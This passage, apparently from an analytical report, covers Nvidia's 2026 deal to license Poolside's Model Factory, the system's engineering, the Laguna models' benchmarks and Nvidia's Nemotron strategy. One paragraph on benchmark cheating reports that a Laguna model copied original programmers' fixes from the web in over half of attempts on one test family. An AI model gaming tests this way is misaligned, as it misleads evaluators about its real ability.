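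The planned round gives that defence some support. Nvidia would have supplied between a quarter and half of the $2 billion, and other investors would have had to decide that Poolside was worth backing with the rest. Nvidia would also have received shares, which might have risen in value. When the other investors held back, Nvidia did not cover the shortfall. It probably would have done so if it were determined to create demand for its chips at any price, since $2 billion is about two days of its revenue at the mid-2026 rate.

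The 2026 deal is less circular than the 2025 plan, because most of the cash is to go to Poolside's shareholders, who can spend it on anything. The $1 billion investment could still return to Nvidia as chip orders, depending on what the founders do next.

### What is left

Kant, Warner and Garcia will run a company that still owns the Model Factory, the Laguna models and its coding-agent software. Yang writes that Bloomberg's sources said it would keep operating independently.

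Poolside also has customers, and Sacra's *Poolside Integrates Power and Compute* lists banks and defence contractors among them. Customers that do not want to run the system on their own machines can use it in a private section of a cloud or through Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service. They pay for control over their code as well as for a good model, so Poolside could keep some of them even if it never trains another model. It could continue to offer Laguna or install another developer's open-weight model in the same software.

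This would be a more ordinary business than the one investors funded in 2024, and a $12 billion valuation is hard to justify on it alone. Laguna will also become outdated quickly without the people who improved it. A bank may accept an older model to avoid sending its code to an outside company, but it can also run other developers' open-weight models on its own machines.

The founders have not announced a new plan. They wrote to their investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision".

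### Project Horizon without CoreWeave

The Texas project continues under the infrastructure company, usually called PIC. Published accounts do not show who owns PIC now. Poolside may have kept a stake or passed the shares to its own investors, so it is unclear whether any of the $12 billion valuation reflects the Texas site.

PIC has been raising money and hiring. In February 2026 the law firm Cahill (2026) announced that it had represented the lead arrangers of a $63 million bridge loan for PIC to buy equipment. On 17 August, three days before the Nvidia deal became public, Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) named Justin Lagasse, formerly of the energy company Avangrid, as chief financial officer under its chief executive, Robert Bonar. The same press release describes Horizon as a 400-megawatt data centre, a fifth of the size Warner and Kant announced ten months earlier. TNW gives its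 capacity as 1.2 gigawatts. PIC's figure is the better guide to what it is developing now, although it may still hope to expand.

At Poolside's planned density, 400 megawatts would supply about 200,000 GPUs, ten times the upper figure in the founders' letter. The site could in principle hold something close to the cluster they say they cannot get. But Global Energy Monitor's *Project Horizon power station* lists the first 250-megawatt gas unit as "pre-construction" and none of the units as operating. In June, Hoodline reported that PIC was still looking for tenants. Banks look for a tenant with a long lease before they finance a data centre, and the most likely candidates are the large technology companies that Poolside was trying to compete with.

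Water is also a problem in that part of Texas. PIC says it will cool its servers with a closed loop filled from groundwater unfit for drinking, and that it will use as much water each day as it takes to irrigate two acres of alfalfa. In October 2026 the local groundwater district approved two drilling permits for the project, according to the Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026). At the same meeting, a separate request for 970 acre-feet of water for a data centre became a contested case.

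### The bet on scientific discovery

The letter hints at what the founders might do with the remaining company. They expect open models to make human-level ability cheap and widely available, while "super intelligence" probably stays in fewer hands. They divide valuable problems into two kinds. A more capable model is enough to solve "intelligence bound" problems, such as writing software, accounting and proving theorems. Other problems are "experiment bound". The founders argue that a hundred thousand brilliant people could not cure cancer just by thinking about it, because they would need results from real experiments.

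From this they conclude that coding and other knowledge work will become a low-margin business, and that the lasting profits will go to companies that use AI for scientific discovery, because competitors cannot simply copy or generate experimental data.

Some evidence supports the first step. According to a summary of AT&T's internal figures relayed by Latent Space, the company already sends 40% of its employees' AI use to open models and wants to reach 60–70%. Its coding costs fell by 56%, with a 2% drop in quality. These are second-hand figures from one company, so they cannot establish a general trend, but this kind of substitution would hurt a company that sells coding models.

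The forecast also helps explain why the founders accepted Nvidia's offer. Poolside sold coding systems, and coding is part of the work they now expect to become a commodity. If they are right, a system for building coding models was worth more in August 2026 than it will be in a few years, and $6 billion was a very good price. In April, they still thought second-tier models could be profitable.

The second step is weaker as a plan for Poolside. The founders write that the revenue from scientific discovery will go to companies that can go "beyond human level capabilities". Models that capable will presumably need the enormous clusters that the founders say they cannot get. Poolside could instead use another developer's model and concentrate on the experiments, but it would then need laboratories, or partners that have them, and a staff quite different from the one it assembled to train coding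 models. The published extracts mention neither.

### A hundred companies or five

In his July 2026 interview with Latent Space, Kant said he would rather live in a world with 100 companies building foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on, than in one with five, "even if I was one of the five". He said the idea of a handful of companies creating all future intelligence had come to feel like a dystopian novel. Poolside would contribute by publishing its research and model weights. According to the programme's summary, he also wanted capable researchers to leave their labs and compete with Poolside.

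About a month later, Poolside agreed to a deal that could move nearly all its researchers to Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. That leaves one fewer independent team training large models from scratch. According to Kant, weights alone would not be enough to start another such team. The Model Factory would help far more, but Poolside licensed it to Nvidia instead of publishing it.

The founders can reasonably defend the deal. Poolside can still license the system to other labs, and the Laguna weights and technical report are already public. The engineers who accept Nvidia's offers will work on Nemotron, whose weights Nvidia also releases, with far more computing power than Poolside could give them. If the founders are right about the cost of next year's models, Poolside could not have remained one of the hundred at the frontier anyway.

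This defence works better for access to models than for the number of companies that can make them. A hundred firms adapting Nemotron would have more choice than a hundred renting from OpenAI, but they would still depend on Nvidia to keep training new versions and releasing the weights. Kant had acknowledged in the interview that Poolside found it easy to choose openness because it was not at the frontier. He said he did not think the founders could have changed their minds if they had had more capital and faced higher expectations.

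## Poolside's Model Factory and the models it produced

Poolside built the Model Factory to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its use in the next model. Kant told Latent Space that this was the metric the company tried to improve, as long as the team could trust its experimental results. When Poolside started in 2023, he said, labs were training models with loose scripts and patched-together data pipelines. He considered the work about 90% engineering, so Poolside had specialists in large distributed systems work alongside its researchers from the start.

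Kant says the small team mostly ran experiments on impulse in its first year and took about 18 months to see that the engineering had to support careful science. According to Poolside's *The hidden engineering behind foundation model building*, the company had lacked ways to test ideas automatically against reliable baselines, trace a change in results back to an earlier decision, and divide a cluster fairly among competing jobs.

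### One change from idea to production

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives enough detail to follow one idea through the system, a way for XS.2 to handle long inputs more efficiently than M.1. Both models use attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. In M.1, every layer draws on all the earlier text. In XS.2, three out of four layers would draw on only a short stretch of recent text, a method called sliding-window attention. With a window of 512 tokens and an input of 131,072, each of those layers stores 1/256 as much. The whole model then needs about a quarter of the memory it would otherwise need for earlier tokens.

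The researcher first writes the experiment as a configuration, which lists the model design, the data and the settings, and commits it to the one repository that holds all of Poolside's research and production code. Every run gets its own ID. Dagster, an open-source program for managing data pipelines, registers the configuration, the run and its outputs as linked records. The links show what each item depends on, and people can follow them in both directions. They can trace a model's test score back to the training run and its settings, or a token in a training file back through filtering and deduplication to the original document.

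This matters because such an experiment is informative only if nothing else changed. Kant said Poolside could still repeat runs from two years earlier.

The job then needs chips. Poolside manages its clusters with Kubernetes, the standard open-source software for placing programs on many machines, and it first based its scheduler on Volcano, which is also open source. Volcano freed chips one machine at a time, so making room for an urgent job could interrupt unrelated jobs that shared the machine. It also read the cluster's state from Kubernetes' own database, which constant changes slowed so much that placing a job took tens of minutes. Poolside wrote a replacement that interrupts whole jobs, chosen to lose the least work, and reads the cluster's state from a faster copy.

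Placement now takes less than a minute. At 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, a new one starts every two to four minutes on average, so long waits at this step would delay everything after it. Poolside advertises a bigger gain on its web page *The Model Factory*, from weeks of scheduling to runs in under an hour. The technical report's figure is more useful because it compares two schedulers at the same company.

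Poolside's data service, Blender, sends data to the chips during training. Training can start while other programs are still preparing the rest of the data. The configuration sets the proportions, for example 20% from one source and 10% from another, and how many times to repeat each. Many labs, Kant said, still convert a training set into its final form and copy it to every machine in the cluster before training starts, and if someone finds a mistake, they have to do it all again.

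Poolside does not change a dataset after storing it. Together with versioned code, this lets the team trace which token entered which run and when. If a model starts to behave oddly halfway through training, they can look up exactly which data it had just been trained on. *Gathering and processing raw materials for the Model Factory*, by Kant and Joe Rowell, a founding engineer at Poolside, describes the pipelines that supply Blender. These pipelines can process about 20 trillion tokens a day, enough to process the whole pool of data behind the first Laguna models in a day and a half.

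Poolside trains its models with a library called Titan, which Rowell and Kant describe in *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*. Its main task is to split a model over many chips without leaving them idle. This is difficult in a mixture-of-experts model because, in almost every layer, each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to be sent back. Poolside spreads the experts over eight H200s. Titan uses eight of the 132 small processors on each H200 to copy tokens, while the rest start calculating on the tokens that have already arrived. Titan began as a copy of the open-source library TorchTitan, and Poolside has made more than 2,200 changes to its copy.

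Tests start automatically while the model is still training. For the attention experiments, Poolside trained models with 16.6 billion parameters, of which 2.3 billion were active, on 335 billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb used earlier, each run took less than 1% of the computation used to pre-train XS.2. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Attention design | Short texts | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
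|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer looks back over the whole text | 0.5389 | 0.308 | 0.290 |
| Three layers in four look back 1,024 tokens | 0.5292 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
| Final design, with a 512-token window and other adjustments | 0.5455 | 0.305 | 0.296 |

The first attempt was worse on all three. Poolside kept the window and adjusted other parts of the attention mechanism one after another until the design no longer did worse. It also trained the baseline five times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and decided to ignore differences below 0.005 on short texts. By that standard, the final design is slightly better than the original on short texts. The long-text averages cover only four tasks each, so the small differences there probably mean little. The new design only had to match the original, since its advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

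Because research and production share the same code, the team could adopt the result by changing a setting. Poolside made four such changes to M.1's design to get XS.2. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1-FP8* (2026), the page for one version of the later model, shows that the company kept this design when it scaled up, with 36 of that model's 48 layers using the 512-token window.

Kant said a large run can use results from the day before, with no cut-off months in advance. Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's newsletter, relays further examples he gave at a 2025 conference in *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1*. One researcher took a new reinforcement learning idea to production in under a week, and another used a simple loop to run 500 variations of a model design over a weekend. These are presumably among the best cases, since Kant chose them for an audience.

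### Failures during a run

Chips break during long training runs. Poolside tests every machine under load before adding it to a run. If a machine fails later, the recovery system replaces it and resumes training from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. An engineer gets a call only if that doesn't work. Kant told Latent Space that nobody got a call during the training of Laguna S 2.1. He added that something usually breaks in the first six hours, typically because of a configuration mistake, but people are at work then.

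A chip that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with. Poolside trains several copies of a model at once on different data and combines their updates, so all the copies should stay identical to the last bit. From time to time the system computes a short fingerprint of each copy, called a hash, and compares the hashes, since any difference means something has gone wrong.

In one run, Poolside traced wildly abnormal updates to a single machine that was making arithmetic errors without reporting any. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. The hash checks have also exposed bugs in Poolside's own code. In one case, the program that saves checkpoints was converting some numbers to a different format, which made one copy of the model slowly drift from the others.

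### How AutoMixer chooses the data

Poolside chose by hand how much code, mathematics and web text to include in M.1's training data. It later concluded that it had repeated some of the best material too often and divided the rest poorly. With more than 50 groups of datasets, there are far too many combinations to test each one on a full-size model.

AutoMixer, the tool Poolside built for XS.2, starts from a mixture of training data that people have chosen and generates about 60 variations on it. It trains a small model of about half a billion parameters on each variation, using some 60 billion tokens, and tests all the models on coding, mathematics and general knowledge. It then fits a statistical model that predicts each kind of score from the proportions in the mixture, so it can search for a better mixture without training more models. A penalty keeps the result close to the original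 mixture, because the predictions become unreliable far from the mixtures it has tried. Training all the small models takes at most about 2% of the computation used to pre-train XS.2.

Poolside checked the result on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the handmade mixture, scores rose by 43% on one coding test and by 41% on a set of school mathematics problems. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would become about 71. AutoMixer had optimised for those tests, so the 39% gain on LiveCodeBench, a coding test it had not used, is better evidence of improvement. Scores on common-sense tests fell, by 6.8% on one and by about 1% on three others. That is a reasonable trade-off for a company that sells coding models, but the choice of tests limits how good AutoMixer's mixtures can be.

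### Setting the learning rate

The learning rate determines how far the training software shifts the parameters after each batch of text. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns less from the same data. The best value depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, so a value that worked for one model may be wrong for the next.

The obvious way to find it is to train the model several times with different learning rates and keep the best, but nobody wants to pay for six full runs to get one model. Poolside trained four small models instead, with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters, at six learning rates each, and estimated the best rate for every combination of model size and amount of data. It then fitted a formula to the results:

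lr = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Larger models and longer runs need lower learning rates. Doubling N lowers the rate by about 27%, and doubling D lowers it by about 17%.

XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters, and about 30 trillion training tokens. Taking logarithms gives

log₁₀ lr = 4.488 − 0.4639 × 9.477 − 0.2661 × 13.477 ≈ −3.495

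so lr ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

One correction remains. The small models processed about 8 million tokens for each adjustment and XS.2 processed 24 million. An average over more text is less noisy, so the software can safely take a larger step. The usual rule multiplies the rate by the square root of the ratio:

3.2 × 10⁻⁴ × √(24/8) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁴

Poolside used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to leave a small margin, and XS.2 trained without the instability that had troubled M.1.

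If the two middle models had about 0.6 and 1.2 billion active parameters, the small runs together took roughly a fifth as much computation as XS.2's pre-training. But Poolside can reuse the formula without further experiments. For a model with 8.5 billion active parameters, the size of Laguna S 2.1, and the same data and batch size, the formula gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The formula's weak point is that Poolside had to extrapolate from small models trained on at most 480 billion tokens to more than 60 times as much data. As a check, Poolside applied the formula to Kimi K2, a much larger model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The formula gave about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, while Moonshot had used 2 × 10⁻⁴. Poolside calls this agreement suggestive, which seems fair because Moonshot trained its model differently in several ways and may not have chosen the best value.

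### AI agents as users

Everything in the factory starts from code and leaves a record, so AI agents can use it as well as people can. Agents at Poolside design and run experiments, monitor training runs, look for the causes of failures and analyse results. Kant said that when he walks past his researchers' desks, their screens are normally full of agents doing this work. The agents have gone furthest in preparing data and are starting to work on model design. People still come up with ideas and help with debugging.

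This helps explain how fewer than 70 researchers can run so many experiments. Each researcher would otherwise have to run at least 140 a month. Most experiments must also be small. Poolside had about 10,000 H200s in July 2026, and even if they had run nothing but experiments, the average experiment could have used at most 720 chip-hours, or eight chips for less than four days.

Kant called Laguna S 2.1 the first of Poolside's own models to contribute meaningfully to this work, though the staff also use other companies' models. In one case Poolside describes, a researcher had it speed up the company's agent harness. It made 20 attempts, measuring the effect of each, and the best made the harness 5.2% faster and cut its memory allocation by about 70%. This was useful engineering, but the researcher had chosen the goal and built the measurements, and such a task requires much less judgement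 from an agent than deciding what to investigate next.

### The Laguna models

Poolside released four Laguna models in under three months.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Parameters, total and active | H200s for pre-training | Start of training to release | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.1 | 28 April | 225.8B, 23.4B | 6,144 | Not given | 63.1% |
| XS.2 | 28 April | 33.4B, 3B | 2,048 | 5 weeks | 57.7% |
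| XS 2.1 | 2 July | 33B, 3B | Not given | Not given | About the same as M.1 |
| S 2.1 | 21 July | 117.6B, 8.5B | 4,096 | 60 days | 78.5% |

The last column gives results on a test in which a model fixes problems in real software projects in several programming languages. The release dates come from Air Street Press.

The short production times are evidence that the factory works, but they exclude most of the effort. Kant said the final run is an anticlimax, announced to the company in one Slack message, and that the real effort goes into the research before it. Poolside worked for three years before it could make a model in weeks. XS.2 also had a head start, because Poolside had just finished pre-training M.1 and could reuse its data pipelines and training code.

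Frequent releases also help Poolside learn which changes improve its models. It used to wait about six months between large training runs, and by then, Kant said, it had made so many changes that nobody could tell which had helped. XS 2.1 and S 2.1 are easier to compare because both were pre-trained on the same data. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, XS 2.1 scored 33.4% and S 2.1 scored 70.2%. That fits Poolside's view that post-training made most of the difference, although S 2.1 is also three and a half times as large.

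For S 2.1, Poolside had 409,000 training environments, mostly tasks with checkable results. About 168,000 involve ordinary software engineering and 83,000 work in a terminal. During reinforcement learning, Poolside gave the model much more time and many more steps per task than any earlier model. Pengming Wang, who helps lead applied research at Poolside, thinks the gains came less from added intelligence than from better habits, such as checking results and not giving up early.

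Reinforcement learning was also the hardest part to speed up. Kant said that pre-training can use more chips at once because the web supplies practically unlimited text, whereas a lab has a limited number of tasks for a model to practise on. Beyond a certain point, adding chips therefore doesn't make reinforcement learning finish sooner. A better scheduler can't fix this, which limits how much faster the factory could have become with the same method.

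On 14 July, a week before it released S 2.1, Poolside started training a new, much larger Laguna M. Kant expected the run to take 39 days, so it would have finished on 22 August, two days after the Nvidia deal became public. It is unclear what happened to the model.

### How good Laguna S 2.1 is

These are Poolside's figures, as of 21 July 2026, for S 2.1 and some of its rivals. SWE-Bench Pro consists of software engineering tasks, and DeepSWE has longer and harder ones.

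| Model | Parameters, total and active | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118B, 8B | 70.2% | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B, 55B | 56.4% | – | – |
| Inkling | 975B, 41B | 63.8% | 54.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max | 1.6T, 49B | 64.0% | 55.4% | 9.0% |
| Tencent Hy3 | 295B, 21B | 71.7% | 57.9% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T, 50B | 88.3% | – | 69.0% |
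| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 88.0% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

This is a very strong result for a model of its size. S 2.1 beat Nvidia's largest listed model by almost 14 points with less than a sixth of the active parameters, and a compressed version fits on a single desktop machine. But S 2.1 was well short of the frontier. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 18 points higher on Terminal-Bench and almost 29 points higher on DeepSWE.

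Poolside measured its own models' scores and used the highest figure it could find for each rival, which favours the rivals. Its model page marks third-party results with an asterisk. Among the rivals above, only DeepSeek's Terminal-Bench score has an asterisk, so Nemotron's 56.4% apparently comes from Nvidia itself.

The main reason for caution is the time limits, which Poolside raised to five hours per task on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro and six on DeepSWE to measure what the model can do without time pressure. Because Poolside had trained the model to keep trying, it would benefit from longer limits more than most. S 2.1 also uses many tokens, averaging 249,000 per attempt on DeepSWE. With its thinking mode off, it averaged 99,000 and its score fell to 16.5%. On Terminal-Bench it still scored 60.4% with thinking off, so its lead over Nemotron does not depend on that mode, though it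 may depend partly on the longer limits.

Cheating is another possible problem, since the model had internet access in most of the tests. At one stage of post-training, Poolside's automatic checker flagged more than half of the attempts on one family of tests because the model had found the original programmer's fix online and copied it. Poolside points out that a customer would want this, but it invalidates the test. Telling the model not to use solutions from the web brought the rate below 2%. The company also had experts review every attempt in one of its high-scoring Terminal-Bench runs. It published the full record of its final test runs, which few AI companies do, so outsiders can look for cheating themselves.

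Few independent tests of Poolside's models are available. LabIndex (2026), a website that tracks AI labs, noted in June that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did not track Poolside and that the scores for the first Laguna models were Poolside's own. NVIDIA's model catalogue page, *Laguna XS 2.1*, also relies on tests run in Poolside's harness.

NC-Bench, a small testing site, has compared the two newer models, scoring S 2.1 at 80.0% overall and XS 2.1 at 75.4%. S 2.1 scored 98.8% on using tools but only 33.3% on following rules, where XS 2.1 scored 46.6%. The tests don't include long programming tasks, so they can neither confirm nor refute Poolside's main claims. The low score for following rules is consistent with Poolside's acknowledgement that, in other companies' harnesses, S 2.1 sometimes uses a tool the way it learned to in Poolside's own, even when the instructions differ.

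Usage figures are encouraging, but they also come from Poolside. S 2.1 processed 450 billion tokens in its first week, four times as many as M.1 and XS.2 had in theirs, Air Street Press reports. One reason may be that it was free to use through the model marketplace OpenRouter.

S 2.1's lead among small models probably lasted less than a month. On 17 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna had scored 84.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Poolside's own table. These figures don't compare Qwen with Laguna directly, and the index measures more than coding. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, as its name suggests, it needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as S 2.1. Even so, a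 model with less than a quarter of S 2.1's parameters had caught up with one that was far ahead of S 2.1 in July. By then DeepSeek had also released a new version of its smaller V4 model.

Poolside's models were already ageing when Nvidia agreed to pay for a licence to the system that produced them, but Nvidia could still use that system to produce new models quickly.

### What a licence transfers

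Much of the method is public. Anyone can apply the learning-rate formula or copy the way AutoMixer works, and the weights of XS.2 and S 2.1 are free, with licences that allow commercial use. Rowell and Kant's blog posts cover the system from data collection to post-training. *The finishing touches*, the last of them, describes a tool that sends updated weights straight from the chips that train a model to the chips that run it. Many of the system's components are also free, including Dagster, Kubernetes and the software on which Poolside based Titan.

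A competent team could therefore build something similar. It would have to write its own scheduler and its own version of Blender, repeat the work behind 2,200 changes to Titan, and gather the data. It would also need a place to run and test other people's code, as Poolside has for about a million software projects, many of which are difficult to install. All this took Poolside three years, though a team that already knew what to build might need less. If the licence includes the source code, Nvidia would have the finished software immediately.

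Kant used the comparison with Foxconn to explain why outsiders, who don't know the history of decisions, couldn't rebuild such a system. A licensee wouldn't have to rebuild it, because it would receive a factory that already works. Taken literally, his argument is therefore a reason to value the licence more, rather than to doubt that the code would be enough.

Poolside also keeps a record of every experiment in the Model Factory, including its settings and results, and its agents can search these records. If Nvidia receives them as well as the code, it can find out what Poolside tried and how it turned out.

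The problems with M.1 show how valuable such a record can be. In preliminary experiments, one setting of the optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters, seemed to work for about 450 billion tokens. Then some of the model's experts stopped working, the damage spread from layer to layer, and training collapsed. During M.1's own training, about 5% of the tokens were meaningless filler, and the model sent all the filler in a batch to the same expert, which could overload it. Before post-training, Poolside also had to add special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Starting them from random values worked for XS.2 but destabilised the much larger M.1. Each problem is simple to fix once the cause is known, and Poolside has published all three, so this knowledge no longer depends on the people who gained it.

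Other knowledge is harder to write down. Kant said the team can tell roughly how good a new model will be within half an hour of using it. He also recalled that five people once spent three weeks on a fault in the optimiser, when the workaround in published papers was a setting that made no sense to the team. A record of that episode would contain the fix, but it would be less help to someone deciding whether to spend three weeks on a new fault or accept a workaround.

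Two cases suggest that people can learn to use the system fairly quickly. Someone outside the core post-training team ran the first post-training stages of XS.2 without needing to coordinate with anyone. An engineer who had been building Poolside's agents became a productive reinforcement learning researcher in about six months, which Kant credited to the factory. However, both worked at Poolside and could ask the colleagues who had written the software, so neither case shows how an outside company would manage with the code alone.

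Nvidia would also have to change the system, which is harder than using it. Poolside tuned Titan to the H200, down to the number of small processors that copy tokens, and had not yet moved its training to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Its scheduler handles jobs of around 10,000 chips, but the clusters now under construction are many times larger. Nvidia could do some of this work itself because it knows its own chips better than Poolside does. But the system has thousands of components that depend on one another, and the people who wrote them know which assumptions will fail first.

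This helps explain the 109 job offers. With the code and records but no staff, Nvidia could probably train another model much like Laguna after some months of study. The staff without a licence would be slower to start because they would have to write everything again, though by Kant's own argument only they could do it. With both, Nvidia could begin adapting the system almost immediately. A leading small model may keep its position for less than a month, so the time saved could account for a good part of the price.

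## Nvidia's plan for its Nemotron open-weight models

Nvidia wants to develop Nemotron, its family of open-weight models, with the Model Factory and the people who built it. Financial News says the aim is a world-class open-weight model that can counter China's best, and that Poolside's developers should work on the largest and most capable Nemotron. The Information described a more ambitious goal in the title of an August article, *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World’s Best Open-Source AI Models*. The main models Nvidia would have to outperform are DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi.

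In June 2026, Nvidia had the highest-scoring American open-weight model, a few points behind the best Chinese one. By December, at least two other American companies had overtaken it, and Nvidia's next generation of models was still a few months away.

### The Nemotron 3 models

Nvidia has used the Nemotron name since 2023, and for a while most of the models were modified versions of Meta's Llama. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the family, dates the full break from Llama to August 2025, when the company released a model it had trained from scratch. Nvidia released the current generation in stages.

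| Model | Released | Parameters, total and active | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6B, 3B | Narrow jobs such as debugging and summarising |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 123.6B, 12B | Reasoning and using tools |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | 33.0B, 3B | Images, video and audio |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 560.5B, 55B | Planning long tasks |
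| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 31.6B, 3B | Fast, routine steps |

Nvidia designed the Nemotron family for AI agents that work for hours and call a model thousands of times. Most of those calls are routine, so a large model can plan the work while a small, fast one does most of it. The fact sheet presents speed and cost per call as Nemotron's advantages and does not claim the highest scores.

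Much of Nemotron 3's speed comes from its design. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Nemotron 3 mostly uses another method, Mamba-2, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The summary can lose details from a long file, so Nvidia keeps some attention layers to look them up. Super and Ultra also predict several tokens at once, check the predictions together and keep those that pass.

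Nvidia trained Super and Ultra in NVFP4, a number format that takes about four bits per parameter. For Ultra that comes to

560.5 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 280 gigabytes,

compared with about 1,120 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. With a little overhead, the smaller version needs three H200s, while the larger one would fill eight.

These choices limit what Nvidia can use from Poolside without changes. Poolside's training library, Titan, is built around attention layers and the H200, so Nvidia would have to add Mamba layers and four-bit training to train a Nemotron with it. Nvidia could instead keep using Megatron-LM, its own pre-training library, and it already publishes tools for preparing data, reinforcement learning and evaluation. Much of the Model Factory therefore overlaps with software Nvidia already has. The parts that don't depend on a model's design, such as the scheduler, the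 linked records of experiments and AutoMixer, would be easier to adopt.

### How open Nemotron is

Anyone may download the main Nemotron models and use them commercially. Nvidia also publishes its training recipes, along with about two million reinforcement learning tasks and more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data, which is far more than most developers of open-weight models release.

A company may use the pre-training data only to train its own AI systems, and Nvidia's terms forbid it from passing the data on. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the company has 14 days to delete every copy. Most of the post-training data is under an ordinary Creative Commons licence, which anyone can rely on permanently.

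Kant wants a hundred companies to build foundation models. A new lab could learn more from Nemotron's recipes and data than from Laguna's weights, but a lab that built its business on the pre-training data would depend on Nvidia not withdrawing it.

### The coalition and the budget

In March 2026 Nvidia founded the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that would help develop the models. The eight founding members were Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Cursor, LangChain, Black Forest Labs and the Indian lab Sarvam. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*, their first project was a base model (one that has finished pre-training but not post-training) that Nvidia and Mistral would develop together and release openly. Nvidia planned to build Nemotron 4 on it.

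The members promised little: Nvidia says only that they "may contribute", and it labels each company's part as an expected contribution. Several also sell or release competing models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, Reflection's Beam and Mistral's Large series, and these companies will presumably put their best people on their own products. This may be one reason Nvidia wanted 109 more engineers of its own.

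Before the Poolside deal, Nvidia's filings showed a $26 billion budget for open-weight models. At its mid-2026 rate, Nvidia spends about $28 billion a year on all its research and development, so the $26 billion must cover several years or include computing costs that Nvidia doesn't record as research and development. It is unclear whether the $6 billion licence fee comes out of this budget. If it does, Nvidia has committed almost a quarter of it to a single deal.

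### Huang's open letter

In July 2026, Jensen Huang published an open letter against restricting open models too early. That month he also said that American leadership in AI would depend on whether an open ecosystem spreads, Financial News reports.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The usual case for restrictions is that developers cannot take weights back once people have copied them, and cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Huang's side can answer that a ban in one country would leave Chinese weights available everywhere else, so it would mostly change whose models people use. That is a good reply as long as the Chinese models are at least as capable as American ones, but it would be weaker if an American company released a model well ahead of them, which is roughly what Nvidia hopes to do.

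Huang also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A general ban would have made it illegal to publish Nemotron's weights and removed a large group of chip users. A ban on Chinese models alone would have suited Nvidia better as a model developer, but it would still have reduced some of the demand for its chips that those models create.

### How a free model could sell chips

Nvidia earns nothing directly when someone downloads Nemotron, but it expects to make money later, when users need chips to run it. For example, an insurer that has been renting a closed model, or has avoided AI to keep its records in-house, might download Nemotron and adapt it to its own documents. It would then need chips, either in its own data centre or from a cloud company. Nvidia has tuned the model to its own chips, and the fact sheet lists only Nvidia processors as supported hardware. If the insurer's agents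 prove useful, it would run more of them and need more chips.

The Nemotron weights are free, but Nvidia's ready-made package for running them requires a subscription with a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year. Nvidia would need to sell more than 1.3 million of these yearly subscriptions to recover $6 billion from them alone, before costs, so chips will have to provide most of the return.

The required increase in chip sales is small by Nvidia's standards. If the company keeps 70 cents of every extra dollar of sales, an assumption made here for illustration, it needs

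$6 billion ÷ 0.7 ≈ $8.6 billion

of additional sales to recover the licence fee, or about eight days of revenue at the mid-2026 rate. To recover the $26 billion as well, it would need about $46 billion, which is 12% of a year's revenue. Spread over four years, that is 3% a year.

These sales count only if Nvidia would not have made them otherwise, which is the hardest part of the case. Kimi and DeepSeek also run on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia does not have to pay for their development. If an American bank would have used Kimi on the same hardware, giving it Nemotron adds very little to Nvidia's sales.

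In *Podcast #21* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is optimised for Amazon's own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

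According to Ergo, Nvidia has a defensive reason to continue with Nemotron, because if the best free models run best on a competitor's hardware, companies that adopt them may buy that hardware. Lambert thinks Nvidia and Amazon are both trying to make good models so common that the profit moves to the chips that run them.

Nvidia may be able to offer better terms than some of these competitors. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, said Ergo came with a revenue-sharing licence, which he described as increasingly common for open models. Nemotron 3 Ultra's licence permits commercial use and does not restrict how people use the output. Nvidia can afford such terms more easily than a company whose main product is the model, because it sells chips.

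### The risk to Nvidia's largest customers

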